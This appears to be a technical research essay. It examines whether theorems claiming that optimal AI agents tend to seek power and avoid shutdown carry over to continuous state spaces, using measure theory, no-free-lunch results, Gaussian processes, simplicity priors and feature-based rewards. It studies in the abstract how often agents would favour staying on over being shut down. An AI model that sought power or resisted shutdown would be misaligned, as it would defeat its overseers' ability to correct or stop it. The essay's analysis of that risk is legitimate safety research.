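The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to the left half of a track and 0 to the right half. Some non-measurable set has as many points as the left half, and its complement has as many as the right half, so a rearrangement can move the rewards of 1 exactly onto that set. The new reward function is not measurable. If a robot's position were slightly random, its average reward under this function would be undefined, so comparing the values of its policies would be meaningless.

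Relabelings are still too flexible to compare sizes even if we allow only measurable ones, which turn measurable sets into measurable sets in both directions. Stretching a track is measurable, so a 1-millimetre track and a 1-kilometre track are copies of each other. The only sizes that measurable relabelings can distinguish are the finite numbers, countable infinity and uncountable infinity.

If one allows only volume-preserving relabelings, length and area matter again. The kilometre track contains a copy of the millimetre track, but not vice versa. Shape still doesn't matter, so a room 2 metres by 2 metres matches a corridor 1 metre by 4 metres, because one can cut the room into two strips and lay them end to end. If relabelings must also preserve distances, shape matters too, and neither the room nor the corridor contains a copy of the other.

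| Allowed relabelings | 1 mm track and 1 km track | 2 × 2 m room and 1 × 4 m corridor |
|---|---|---|
| All, or all measurable ones | Equal | Equal |
| Volume-preserving | The 1 km track is larger | Equal |
| Distance-preserving | The 1 km track is larger | Unranked |

A smaller group of relabelings preserves more differences between regions but leaves more pairs of regions unranked. Some features of the model help to narrow the choice of group. Turner and Tadepalli require a relabeled parameter, such as a reward function, to stay in the set of parameters under consideration. If that set contains only continuous reward functions, this rules out cutting the room into strips, because the rewards would usually jump where the strips meet. The dynamics can also rule out relabelings. If the robot's speed is limited, stretching a track changes how long the robot takes to cross it, so the stretched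 track no longer offers a copy of the same options. The choice of coordinates remains open, since a relabeling that preserves volume measured by speed doesn't generally preserve volume measured by energy.

### What no-free-lunch theorems found

The same symmetry appeared earlier in research on search algorithms, which look for a good value of an unknown function by sampling one point at a time and can use earlier values to choose the next point. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the original no-free-lunch theorem, which states that if the function has finitely many possible inputs and outputs, all algorithms that never sample a point twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions. Later work showed that this also holds for the average over any set of functions that contains all rearrangements of its members. An orbit is the smallest set of this kind.

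In *Continuous lunches are free plus the design of optimal optimization algorithms*, Auger and Teytaud (2010) proved that the natural extension of the no-free-lunch theorem to countably infinite domains fails, but that a weaker form holds because all algorithms perform equally well under some non-trivial distributions over functions. For continuous domains, they concluded that no such theorem holds.

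Alabert, Berti and colleagues (2015), in *No-Free-Lunch theorems in the continuum*, trace the negative result to the assumption that the random function is measurable. Without that assumption, they give two examples in which no algorithm has an advantage. In one, the values at all points are independent draws from the same distribution. In the other, the function is constant and its level is random. They prove that if the function is measurable and its values have finite variance, only the constant case remains, so the values at any two points are equal with probability 1.

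Their proof uses the covariance of the values at two points, which measures how strongly they vary together. If no algorithm has an advantage, this covariance must be the same for every pair of different points, however far apart they are. But for a measurable function, the values at two points must on average become almost perfectly correlated as the points move closer together. The covariance must then be the largest possible for every pair, which makes all the values equal. So a measurable reward function whose distribution treats all points of a track alike gives the agent no reason to prefer any point to another.

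Alabert and colleagues also prove that if the values are independent and the function is measurable, the value at almost every point isn't random. This is because independent values average out. If one divides a track into n pieces with independent uniform rewards, the average reward over the track has a variance of 1/(12n), which tends to 0 as the pieces shrink. The variance of the average over any shorter stretch also tends to 0.

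When rewards are independent at every point, the probability that a robot prefers shutdown depends on how precisely it can move. Suppose shutdown is a single state with its own uniform reward. If the robot can control its position only to within a centimetre, it collects the average reward of the pieces in that centimetre. As the pieces shrink, this average tends to 1/2 everywhere on every track, so the probability that the robot prefers shutdown tends to 1/2. If the robot can stop on an exact piece, it can find a reward close to 1 on any track, so the probability tends to 0.

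Another of their examples shows that a set can be symmetric when a probability distribution over it is not. A fair coin toss assigns 0 or 1 to every point of a track except one special point, where 0 has probability 2/3. The set of possible functions contains all rearrangements of its members, but the distribution treats one point differently, so an algorithm that samples that point first has different prospects from one that doesn't. A set's closure under relabeling is therefore not enough to justify a claim about probability.

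Some researchers think measurability should not be required. In *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009) prove a version of the theorem for domains of any size, using only sets and rearrangements. They show that for any two algorithms and any function, there is another function on which the second algorithm finds the same values, in the same order, as the first found on the original. They argue that probabilistic language "drags probability into a situation where it does not belong". Vose calls measurability an artificial constraint. Alabert and colleagues grant that the constraint is very restrictive from a purely set-theoretic point of view, but consider it natural for a continuum, which has lengths and distances as well as points.

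The case for measurability is stronger for claims about power-seeking than in this debate, because values on a continuous space are usually integrals over occupancy measures, and integrals require measurable rewards. The set-theoretic theorem shows that a matching between functions still exists, but a matching between infinite sets doesn't show that one kind of goal is more probable than another.

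The negative result still holds if we allow only volume-preserving relabelings. Swapping two points preserves volume, so a distribution that is invariant under all volume-preserving relabelings is also exchangeable, and a measurable reward function with finite variance must again be constant. Alabert and colleagues leave open whether more distributions qualify if all algorithms only have to find equally good best values. A power-seeking claim also concerns only the best value an agent can reach, and the invariance argument needs only one swap.

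For example, suppose two rooms have the same shape, and the right one also opens onto an annex. Rewards vary continuously within each space, and a patient agent can settle anywhere. A swap exchanges each point of the left room with the corresponding point of the right room and leaves the annex alone. If the distribution of rewards is invariant under this swap, going right is at least as likely to be favoured as going left, and the difference between the two probabilities is the probability that the highest reward lies in the annex. The rewards don't have to be independent or exchangeable, and no relabeling has to scatter the points of a room.

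## Choosing a probability distribution over reward functions

The swap argument carries over to infinite state spaces if the probability distribution over reward functions is invariant under the swap. Many distributions meet this condition, and how strongly agents favour the larger set of options depends on which one is used. We cannot avoid this choice by making all reward functions equally likely, because no distribution does that on a continuous state space, although independent uniform draws do when there are finitely many states and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

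### Why volume has no infinite-dimensional version

A reward function on eight states is a list of eight numbers, or a point in eight-dimensional space. To make all points in a bounded set equally likely, one gives each part of the set a probability proportional to its volume. Volume is a neutral choice because it is translation-invariant, meaning that adding the same reward function to every member of a set moves the set without changing its volume.

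A reward function on a continuous track has a value at each of infinitely many positions, so the space of these functions has infinitely many dimensions. Eldredge (2016) proves in *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* that a translation-invariant measure on such a space gives every nonempty open set infinite size or every set size 0. The proof uses balls. Suppose rewards vary continuously along the track, and let the distance between two reward functions be the largest gap between their rewards at any position. The ball of radius 1 around the zero function then contains every reward function whose values stay strictly between −1 and 1.

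1. Take a reward function that is 0 everywhere except for a bump of height 1/2 in the right half of the track. Take another with its bump in the next quarter, another with its bump in the next eighth, and so on without end.
2. Any two of these functions differ by 1/2 at the top of a bump, so the balls of radius 1/4 around them do not overlap. All of these small balls lie inside the ball of radius 1.
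3. Translation turns each small ball into any other, so a translation-invariant measure gives them all the same size.
4. If that size is positive, the large ball has infinite size. If it is 0, the whole space has size 0, because countably many small balls are enough to cover it.

With finitely many states, the argument fails at the first step because only finitely many small balls fit. For eight states, 65,536 (4^8) fit.

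*Integration with filters* (2020) notes that in an infinite-dimensional space, even a finitely additive measure cannot be translation-invariant and also give every ball a positive, finite size. A large ball contains any number of disjoint smaller balls of equal radius, and these would all have the same positive size, so the size of the large ball could not be finite. Some translation-invariant measures do exist, such as the one that counts the points in a set and another, on infinite sequences of numbers, that *In search of a Lebesgue density theorem for R^∞* (2008) discusses. But Eldredge points out that counting points gives no useful information about open sets, and the measure on sequences is so large that countably many sets of finite size cannot cover the space.

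### Independent rewards at every position

With countably many states, one can draw each state's reward independently, which doesn't require a notion of volume. Eldredge explains that one can multiply infinitely many probability distributions together, but can't do the same with lengths. If each state's reward has a range of length 2, the product of the lengths is infinite, and if each range has length 1/2, the product is 0. Probability distributions avoid this problem because each has a total of exactly 1.

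On a continuous track the product distribution still exists, but it gives probabilities only to events that depend on the rewards at countably many positions. The best reward in a region depends on the rewards at all of its uncountably many positions. For example, suppose that each position's reward is an independent uniform draw between 0 and 1, and that the reward at one position, chosen uniformly at random, is then changed to 5. Any countable list of positions includes the chosen one with probability 0, so the change does not affect any probability that the product distribution gives. But the best reward on the track is now 5, and if the position is chosen from the right half only, the best reward is always on the right.

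Independent draws therefore do not determine what the best reward in a region is or where it lies. Forbidding rewards above 1 makes the supremum in every region 1 with probability 1. This does not determine whether any position reaches the supremum, because one can still give a randomly chosen position a reward of exactly 1. In the hall with countably many loops and independent uniform rewards, no best loop existed and every action had optimality probability 0, but on the continuum the optimality probability is undefined.

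Eldredge avoids this case and uses random functions that vary continuously, for which the rewards at the countably many rational positions determine the best reward in a region.

### White noise

If a track is divided into pieces h metres wide, and the pieces have independent rewards with a fixed variance, the rewards average out over any stretch as h shrinks. Giving each reward variance 1/h prevents this, because the average reward over a stretch of L metres then has variance 1/L, however small h is. The limit as h goes to 0 is white noise.

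Under white noise, an agent that spreads its time evenly over a stretch of track has a well-defined average reward. The standard deviation of that average is 1 if the stretch is a metre long, 10 if it is a centimetre and 1,000 if it is a micrometre. The average is undefined for an agent that settles at a single point, as agents do in most of the power-seeking examples.

Mandel (2023), in *Introduction to Infinite Dimensional Statistics and Applications*, explains the same failure by adding up infinitely many fixed waves, each multiplied by a random coefficient. The result is a random function in the usual sense only if the variances of the coefficients have a finite sum. White noise gives every coefficient a variance of 1, so the variances have an infinite sum.

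### A distribution over distributions

The same difficulty appears in a finite environment when we ask what holds for most distributions over reward functions. A reward function on eight states takes eight numbers to describe, but a distribution over such functions takes infinitely many. A uniform choice among distributions would therefore need the kind of measure that Eldredge's theorem rules out.

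The online post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* argues that "for most distributions" should mean that the claim has a probability above 1/2 under some broad, uninformative distribution over distributions. Turner and colleagues instead require a majority within each orbit, which is a local condition. The post's author considers this close to "proving the thesis by assuming the conclusion" and adds that arbitrary relabelings ignore the structure of the environment. According to the post, Turner and colleagues cited the lack of an infinite-dimensional uniform measure in a reply to a reviewer.

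The post proves that the author's version of the question makes sense for a finite MDP. Write

f(R) = [V*(s1) − R(s1)] − [V*(s2) − R(s2)],

where s1 and s2 are two states and V* is the optimal value under R. State s1 has at least as much POWER as s2 exactly when the average of f over the distribution is 0 or more. The function f is measurable because each optimal value is the highest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards. The standard definition of a measurable set of distributions makes every such average a measurable function of the distribution. So the set of distributions that rank s1 at least as high as s2 is measurable. The proof extends to countably many states if rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, because the optimal value is then a limit of values over finite horizons.

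The author's first attempt at a distribution over distributions draws one reward function uniformly and assigns it probability 1. In the eight-state environment, R1 then ranks at least as high as shutdown whenever the larger of two uniform draws exceeds a third draw, which has probability 2/3. As the author notes, this is equivalent to a uniform distribution over reward functions.

The second attempt uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions around a chosen centre, here the uniform distribution. A concentration parameter α sets how closely the random distributions resemble the centre. The author calculates that the probability of any set of reward functions, averaged over the random distributions, equals its probability under the centre, and concludes that the choice of centre had already decided the answer. The author also objects that the process produces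 only discrete distributions.

The original aim was to find the probability that a random distribution gives s1 at least as much POWER as s2, and this probability, unlike the average, depends on α. When α is close to 0, each random distribution puts nearly all its weight on a single reward function, and R1 has at least as much POWER as shutdown with probability 2/3, as in the first attempt. For α = 10, an approximate calculation gives 93%. As α grows, the random distributions approach the uniform one, under which R1 has a POWER of 2/3 and shutdown has 1/2, so the probability tends to 1. The Dirichlet process therefore gives an informative answer, but the answer depends on the value of α, which ignorance about goals does not determine.

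In a comment under the post, the author argues by repeated halving that no uniform measure exists. Each half of the interval from 0 to 1 gets probability 1/2, each quarter of the unit square gets 1/4, and in the limit no subset can have positive measure. This is wrong for countably many bounded rewards. The product of uniform distributions exists, and it gives probability 1/2 to the set of reward functions whose first reward is below 1/2. The halving argument shows only that the set on which every reward is below 1/2 has probability 0. The product is also translation-invariant in one sense, because it does not change if we add a fixed amount to each state's reward and wrap totals above 1 around to 0. Eldredge's theorem does not rule it out, because it gives probability 0 to every ball of radius less than 1/2, where the distance between two reward functions is their largest difference at any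 state.

The author also suggests treating reward functions as the same if they differ only in ways that do not matter. In a deliberately silly example, functions on a track count as the same whenever they agree at position 0, which reduces the space of reward functions to a line. Describing rewards by a few features is a less drastic version of this.

### Bertrand's chords

Even where a uniform distribution exists, it depends on how one describes the possibilities. In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies less than half a radius from the centre.

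| What one chooses uniformly | Why | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The distance of the midpoint from the centre, along a radius | Half of the radius qualifies | 1/2 |
| Two endpoints on the circumference | With one corner of the triangle at the first endpoint, the second must fall on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| The midpoint, anywhere in the disc | A disc with half the radius has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

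Reward functions raise the same problem. Suppose the agent wants to hold one target speed in the 2-kilogram vehicle, whose low gear covers speeds from 0 to 4 metres per second and whose high gear covers 6 to 9. If the target speed is uniform between 0 and 9 metres per second, it lies in low gear's range with probability 44% and in high gear's with probability 33%. If the target's kinetic energy is uniform between 0 and 81 joules, the probabilities are 20% and 56%.

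In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the answer to Bertrand's problem should not depend on the size or position of the circle, because the problem does not mention them. Suppose someone throws straws from far away onto a floor with a circle drawn on it. The chords that the straws make should follow the same pattern in a smaller circle, or in one a little to the left. Of the three methods, only the one that chooses a distance along a radius has this property, so Jaynes's answer was 1/2.

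In 2015 Alon Drory argued that the same principle can justify the other two answers. If someone throws darts at the disc and draws each chord with a dart at its midpoint, the invariant distribution gives 1/4. If someone spins a pointer twice to choose the endpoints, it gives 1/3. The symmetries depend on the procedure that produces the chord, and the word "random" does not specify a procedure.

For reward functions, the corresponding procedure is whatever gives an agent its goals. A modeller might argue that this procedure does not depend on where the track's zero mark is, so shifting every reward function along the track should leave the distribution unchanged. Statisticians call a random function with this property stationary. The modeller has to specify the coordinate, because a function that is stationary in speed is not stationary in energy.

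### Gaussian processes

Stationary random functions are easy to construct with Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of positions have a joint normal distribution. The average reward at each position and the covariance of the rewards at each pair of positions determine the process. It is stationary if the average is the same everywhere and the covariance depends only on the displacement between the positions. *Constructive Quantum Field Theory on Curved Surfaces and Related Topics* (2025) describes Gaussian probability measures as the substitute for the missing volume in infinite dimensions. The categorical post lists Gaussian processes among its candidates for further work but doesn't try one.

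The covariance includes a correlation length, roughly the distance over which rewards remain similar. With one common choice of covariance, the correlation between rewards d metres apart is exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the correlation length. This correlation is 0.61 at a distance of ℓ, 0.14 at 2ℓ and 0.01 at 3ℓ. Choosing a correlation length of a metre means assuming that an agent that values one spot will value the spots within arm's reach almost as much.

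The covariance also sets how smooth the rewards are. Mandel constructs random functions on a rectangle from waves and gives each wave's coefficient a variance of λ^−α, where λ increases with how rapidly the wave oscillates. A larger exponent α suppresses rapid waves more strongly:

| Exponent α | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | White noise, with no reward at any single point |
| Above 1 | A random function whose square has a finite average |
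| Above 2 | Enough to make the function continuous |
| Above 3 | Enough to make the function differentiable |

Exponential decay instead of power-law decay gives functions with continuous derivatives of every order. Mandel's waves are all 0 at the walls of the rectangle, so rewards near the walls are close to 0. A modeller who used this construction for a room would make agents care mostly about the middle of it, perhaps unintentionally.

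A Gaussian process favours goals that spread over the whole space. If the process is stationary and rewards at distant points are nearly independent, a reward function that is 1 near one spot and 0 everywhere else has probability 0. Many goals that people would describe in a sentence, such as reaching a particular door, have this form.

A modeller with finitely many states can hedge by choosing a broad distribution. With eight states, for example, any two normal distributions that allow every list of rewards agree about which sets of reward functions have probability 0, so evidence can always move a modeller from one towards the other. With infinitely many states, two normal distributions can disagree about these sets. Suppose one distribution draws each state's reward independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and another does the same with mean 0.1. With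 probability 1, the average reward over the first N states tends to 0 under the first distribution and to 0.1 under the second as N grows. Each distribution therefore gives probability 0 to a set of reward functions that has probability 1 under the other. Mandel shows that one can still update a distribution on evidence without a notion of volume, by reweighting it according to how well each function predicts the data, but reweighting never gives positive probability to a set that started with probability 0.

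### Where the best position lies

A power-seeking claim also requires knowing where the highest reward tends to be. Suppose an agent stands at the 1-metre mark of a 5-metre corridor, the distribution of rewards is stationary along it, and the agent can settle anywhere without penalty. It goes right if the highest reward is in the 4 metres to its right. One might expect this to happen 80% of the time.

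In *Is the location of the supremum of a stationary process nearly uniformly distributed?* (2011), Samorodnitsky and Shen show that the position of the highest value need not be uniform. A position at an end of the corridor has neighbours on only one side, so fewer nearby positions can have a higher value. For a large class of continuous stationary functions with a single highest point, the position is uniform only if the highest points recur with a period equal to the corridor's length. Otherwise, the highest value lies exactly at an end with positive probability.

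Stationarity alone does not even guarantee that the longer side contains the best position at least half the time. Suppose that, from left to right, rewards decline slowly for a kilometre, rise steeply over the next metre and then repeat, with the pattern's starting point uniformly random. The 5-metre corridor almost always lies entirely on a decline, so the best position is its left end and the agent goes left, even if the right side is longer.

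A stationary Gaussian process rules this out because, as Samorodnitsky and Shen note, reversing its direction leaves its distribution unchanged. The best position is therefore as likely to lie in the last metre of the corridor as in the first, so the right-hand side contains it at least half the time. This is the swap argument with a mirror reflection as the swap. The margin between right and left is the probability that the best position lies in the middle 3 metres.

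How large the margin is depends on the correlation length and the smoothness. In the limiting cases, one can calculate the probability that the best position is to the right:

| Corridor and rewards | Probability |
|---|---|
| Much longer than the correlation length | 80% |
| Much shorter, with jagged rewards | 70% |
| Much shorter, with smooth rewards | 50% |

In the last row, the rewards along the corridor are almost a straight line, so the best position is equally likely to be at either end. The middle row uses the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a Gaussian process whose graph is continuous but jagged everywhere. Over short distances it behaves like Brownian motion, whose highest point is in the first fifth of an interval about 30% of the time.

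The first row follows from a theorem in the companion paper, *Distribution of the supremum location of stationary processes* (2011). Samorodnitsky and Shen prove that the distribution of the highest value's position approaches uniform as the interval grows, if high values that are far apart are nearly independent and no single number remains a likely value for the maximum. The chance that a stretch of the corridor contains the best position then tends to the stretch's share of the length. This is the closest of these results to a continuous theorem that larger regions are more likely to contain the best position. It does not require normal distributions, but it holds only on a line, in the limit of long intervals.

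### High rewards and volume

In more dimensions, results about extreme values lead to the same conclusion. *Extremes of multidimensional stationary Gaussian random fields* (Soja-Kukieła, 2016) starts from a known formula for stationary Gaussian rewards with a fixed variance, in which the probability that some reward in a region exceeds a high threshold is approximately the region's volume times a factor that depends on the threshold and on how rough the rewards are. A region with four times the volume is therefore about four times as likely to contain an exceptionally high reward, whatever its shape.

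Soja-Kukieła also considers regions that grow as the threshold rises. Here, one unit of volume contains, on average, one separate patch of rewards above the threshold. If distant rewards become independent quickly enough, the probability that a region of volume v contains no reward above the threshold tends to e^−v, which is 37% for 1 unit and 2% for 4 units. If a 1-unit region and a 4-unit region are far enough apart to be nearly independent, the larger one contains the highest reward with probability about 80%. If correlations fade more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the logarithm of the distance, a random factor multiplies v in the formula.

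Drawing the reward function from a continuous Gaussian process avoids the tie between infinite sets of options that arises with independent draws. The highest reward on a 1-metre track is then finite and random, as it is on a 4-metre track, but it tends to be higher on the longer track. This is because the correlation length determines roughly how many separate chances of a high reward a region contains, and the longer track contains more of them.

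The volume of a region must be measured in coordinates that depend on how the rewards vary. *Extrema of locally stationary Gaussian fields on growing manifolds* (2015) cites a theorem for rewards whose roughness varies from place to place. The chance that a region contains a high reward then depends on a weighted volume that counts rough areas more heavily. If rewards vary ten times as quickly along a 1-metre track as along a 4-metre track, the short track counts as 10 metres and the long one as 4, so the short track is more likely to contain an exceptionally high reward. A claim that agents favour the larger of two regions is therefore a claim that they favour the region across which their possible rewards vary more.

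Volume can also stop mattering when the variance of the reward is highest at one point. *On maximum of Gaussian random field having unique maximum point* (2019) studies random functions of this kind, for which the probability of a very high reward depends only on how the function behaves close to that point. If designers tend to place the strongest rewards and penalties near a charging station, the highest rewards will usually be there, even if the rest of the building is a thousand times larger.

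### Simplicity-weighted rewards

One can also weight reward functions by how short their descriptions are, as Ofer suggested in the exchange with Turner about the log. A standard way to make this precise is to fix a programming language and give each reward function a weight proportional to 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The weights have a finite sum if no program is the beginning of another.

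A probability distribution over programs that compute reward functions works on any state space whose states have finite descriptions, because there are only countably many programs. Most reward functions on an infinite state space have no program and get probability 0. But the distribution gives a positive probability to the goal of reaching one particular state, which an invariant distribution over infinitely many states can't do.

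A simplicity prior over reward functions favours states that are easy to describe. In an endless corridor, a simple code takes about 2 log₂ n bits to specify state n, so the goal "reach state n" has a weight proportional to 1/n². Among such goals, state 1 has 61% of the weight and the first ten states have 94%, which leaves 6% for the infinitely many others. Extending a region therefore adds little weight to it if the new states have long descriptions.

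The result for shutdown depends on the programming language. Suppose the only other possible goal is to be in the shutdown state. If its program is as long as the one for state 1, shutdown is the goal 38% of the time. This rises to 83% if its program is 3 bits shorter and falls to 7% if it is 3 bits longer. Switching languages changes the length of every program by at most some constant number of bits. That constant is small relative to the length of a very long program, but a constant of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

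A weaker form of the swap argument still holds. If the swap takes k bits to describe, then swapping the rewards lengthens a reward function's shortest program by at most about k bits. The swapped function therefore has at least about 2^−k times the original's weight. If the swap turns every reward function that favours the smaller option B into one that favours the larger option A, then A is at least about 2^−k times as likely to be favoured as B. This lower bound is about one half for k = 1 and a thousandth for k = 10. A can therefore be less likely to be favoured than B if the goals that favour B are easier to describe.

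Ofer and Turner disagreed about what this weighting implies for the environment with the log. Independent draws removed the preference for staying on, but some of it could return under this weighting, because a reward function that ignores the log usually has a shorter description than one that depends on its details. Turner accepted that POWER and optimality probability would reflect such a weighting but doubted that any general tendency would appear. Neither calculated an example. The answer would depend on the description language, particularly on how many bits it takes to describe the world while leaving out the log.

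## Describing rewards by finitely many features

Every distribution over reward functions on a continuous space needs some assumption about how rewards vary from place to place. A modeller can avoid this by restricting the goals and leaving the states infinite. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of d features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

The features φ are fixed functions of the state, such as a robot's speed or whether it is indoors, and only the weights w differ between agents. Each goal is then a list of d numbers, however many states there are.

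### What the restriction provides

The value of a policy is the same weighted sum applied to its successor features, which are the expected discounted sums of each feature along the policy's path. Two policies with the same successor features earn the same return under every reward function in the family, so d numbers can replace an occupancy measure on a continuous space.

Describing rewards by d features removes several of the earlier difficulties. Relabelings permute the feature weights, so an orbit has at most d! members (24 for four features) and "at least as many" has its ordinary meaning again. If the features are measurable, any permutation of their weights gives a measurable reward function. The weights lie in d-dimensional space, where volume is defined, so a modeller can draw them uniformly from a ball or a sphere.

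Describing rewards by finitely many features doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. The stopping chain needs only one feature, equal to 1 − 1/n in the terminal state that the agent reaches from state n. If that feature has positive weight and the agent maximizes average reward, stopping later is always better, so there is no best place to stop.

### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli state their theorem for decision rules with parameters that one can permute, such as a list of weights. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, for example outcomes an agent can reach without seeking power and outcomes that require it. A decision rule takes a parameter setting and returns the probability that the agent ends up in each set. The rule is retargetable from A to B if some permutation of the parameter turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than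 A.

In the n-fold version, every orbit has n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The permuted settings belong to the set of settings under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when they start from different settings.

The theorem then states that in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This holds because the n permutations produce n separate copies of the group of settings that favour A, and every setting in these copies favours B. For example, if two settings favour A and n is 3, at least six settings favour B.

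A retargetable rule doesn't have to maximise reward. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers lets him survive, so the rule is 5-fold retargetable. Rules that minimise utility, or that choose at random among all outcomes above some threshold, are also retargetable if B contains enough copies of A. A rule that always picks death isn't retargetable, because no parameter changes its choice.

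Turner and Tadepalli note that the theorem doesn't assume a finite environment, but they did not see how to apply it to, for example, partially observable environments with infinitely many states. Describing rewards by finitely many features is one way to apply it to infinite state spaces, because the parameter is still a finite list. The modeller still has to find suitable permutations. A swap of two features works if it turns every list of feature totals available through A into one available through B. The chain of inequalities from the finite proof then applies, with suprema over possibly infinite sets of lists.

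### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They ask whether an agent whose reward depends only on the last screen leaves the first room within 1,000 steps.

Suppose first that a reward function can assign any number to any screen. Far more final screens are possible if the agent leaves, because the final screen can then show other rooms, scores and inventories. In each orbit, therefore, at least n times as many reward functions make a perfect optimiser leave as make it stay, where n is the number of final screens possible after leaving divided by the number possible after staying, rounded down.

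Now suppose the reward is a weighted sum of four features, the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets in the final inventory. An agent that stays can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three therefore gives a guaranteed ratio of 3. The game is the same, but the ratio now depends on the number of item types instead of the number of screens.

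With the features, the argument still depends partly on the screens. If all four weights are negative, an empty inventory is best, and the agent can have one inside or outside the room. Turner and Tadepalli settle this case by assuming that the agent chooses uniformly among the best final screens, most of which lie outside the room.

The argument needs assumptions about exploration when agents are trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error from rewards. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms and finish with a sword, or with a sword and a key. They assume that all four weights are positive and different. They reason that if training produces an agent that stays, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, so swapping the two weights produces an agent that leaves to get the sword. They exclude equal weights because a permutation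 doesn't change them, and an agent without a reward signal tends to stay.

Under these assumptions, a perfect optimiser would never stay, because a sword and a key together give more reward than a key alone whenever both weights are positive. The swap therefore matters only for imperfect training, where the conclusion depends on an assumption about how the algorithm responds to its weights. Turner and Tadepalli report no training runs of their own. They also treat the weights as an input to training, and these weights need not match what the trained agent values, a distinction Turner later stressed.

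An algorithm that explores badly isn't retargetable. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never obtained the first key in published experiments, so any weights on the items would have given it the same training signal, and permuting the weights could not have made it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed for exploration, to be much more retargetable, and they speculate that retargetability will increase as algorithms improve.

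### Three features, then four

Suppose a drone can switch off for good, or hover for any length of time over any point of a lake or a forest. Its only objective is to maximize its long-run average reward. Three features indicate whether the drone is off, over the lake or over the forest, each equal to 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. With these features, the drone has only three kinds of outcome, even though it has infinitely many positions.

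As with Pac-Man's three outcomes, flying is better in four of the six arrangements of the weights 2, 1 and 0, regardless of the lake's area.

The table adds a fourth feature and uses the weights 3, 2, 1 and 0, which have 24 arrangements. The last column gives the probability that flying is better if the weights are independent normal draws with mean 0 and equal variance. Drawing them uniformly from a sphere gives the same probabilities, because rescaling all the weights doesn't change the best choice.

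| Fourth feature | Flying better | Off better | Tie | Probability that flying is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (weights 2, 1 and 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Being over a town, where the drone can also hover | 18 | 6 | 0 | 75% |
| Being off in a second place, separate from the first | 12 | 12 | 0 | 50% |
| Noise, which the drone makes whenever it flies | 18 | 2 | 4 | 63% |

The noise feature isn't interchangeable with the others. Hovering over the lake now has two features and being off has one, so no permutation turns being off into hovering, and the theorem doesn't apply. Its conclusion also fails, because with weights 0, −1, −2 and −3, switching off is better in 14 arrangements and flying in 10. These weights give the same counts as before in the rows for the town and the second place.

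Dropping a feature also affects how often each option is better. Without the forest feature, hovering over the forest always earns 0. With weights 2 and 1 on the other two features, flying is better in one arrangement of the weights and switching off in the other. Changing a feature's scale has a similar effect. If the "off" feature in the three-feature version equals 3 instead of 1, switching off is better in four of the six arrangements.

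The choice of features therefore affects the result as much as the choice of states did in the finite theorems. The conclusion also covers only goals that the chosen features can describe, which here excludes hovering a drone over a particular boat. A modeller who adds a feature for every boat, and then for every position, ends up with the infinite-dimensional problem again.

### How continuous-control research draws random rewards

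Researchers who train simulated robots also have to choose a family of rewards. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent first learns from recorded movements without any rewards, then has to act on a given reward function with no further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that never use rewards in training from those that practise on random rewards drawn from a distribution the researchers choose in advance (a prior). The papers discussed here measure task performance, not power-seeking, but they are useful for a power-seeking claim because they show which reward families researchers can work with and how much the choice matters.

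Many methods use successor features. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) shows that they give an optimal policy for every reward function that is a weighted sum of the features. For any other reward function, the method finds the closest weighted sum and discards the difference. If a boat covers 1% of the lake and only the boat is rewarded, the closest sum gives the lake a weight of 0.01, so under that sum the drone gets the same reward over the boat as anywhere else on the lake. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same limit on which reward functions can be recovered exactly.

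The approximation can still work well. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one such method performs about 80% as well as agents trained on each task separately. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) compared methods with 512 features each on simulated walking, running and navigation tasks, and found that learned features did better overall than random ones.

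In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (2024), Frans, Park and colleagues trained agents on an equal mixture of three kinds of reward: reaching a random goal, a random linear function of the state, and a small neural network with random weights. They avoided completely random functions because the no-free-lunch theorem implies that these have no compact description. The table compares their agent with two that use linear methods, on a scale from 0 to 100.

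| Tasks | Mixture of random rewards | Forward-backward method | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Walking and running robots | 51.5 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 57 | 24 | 18 |

These agents differ in more than their priors, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. The linear methods also were not always worse. On the task of making the walking robot move at a given velocity, the forward-backward agent scored 64 and the mixture agent 34. Frans and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of agent on every subset of the three reward types with the same training budget. The full mixture had the highest total score, but they still call their choice of prior "somewhat ad hoc".

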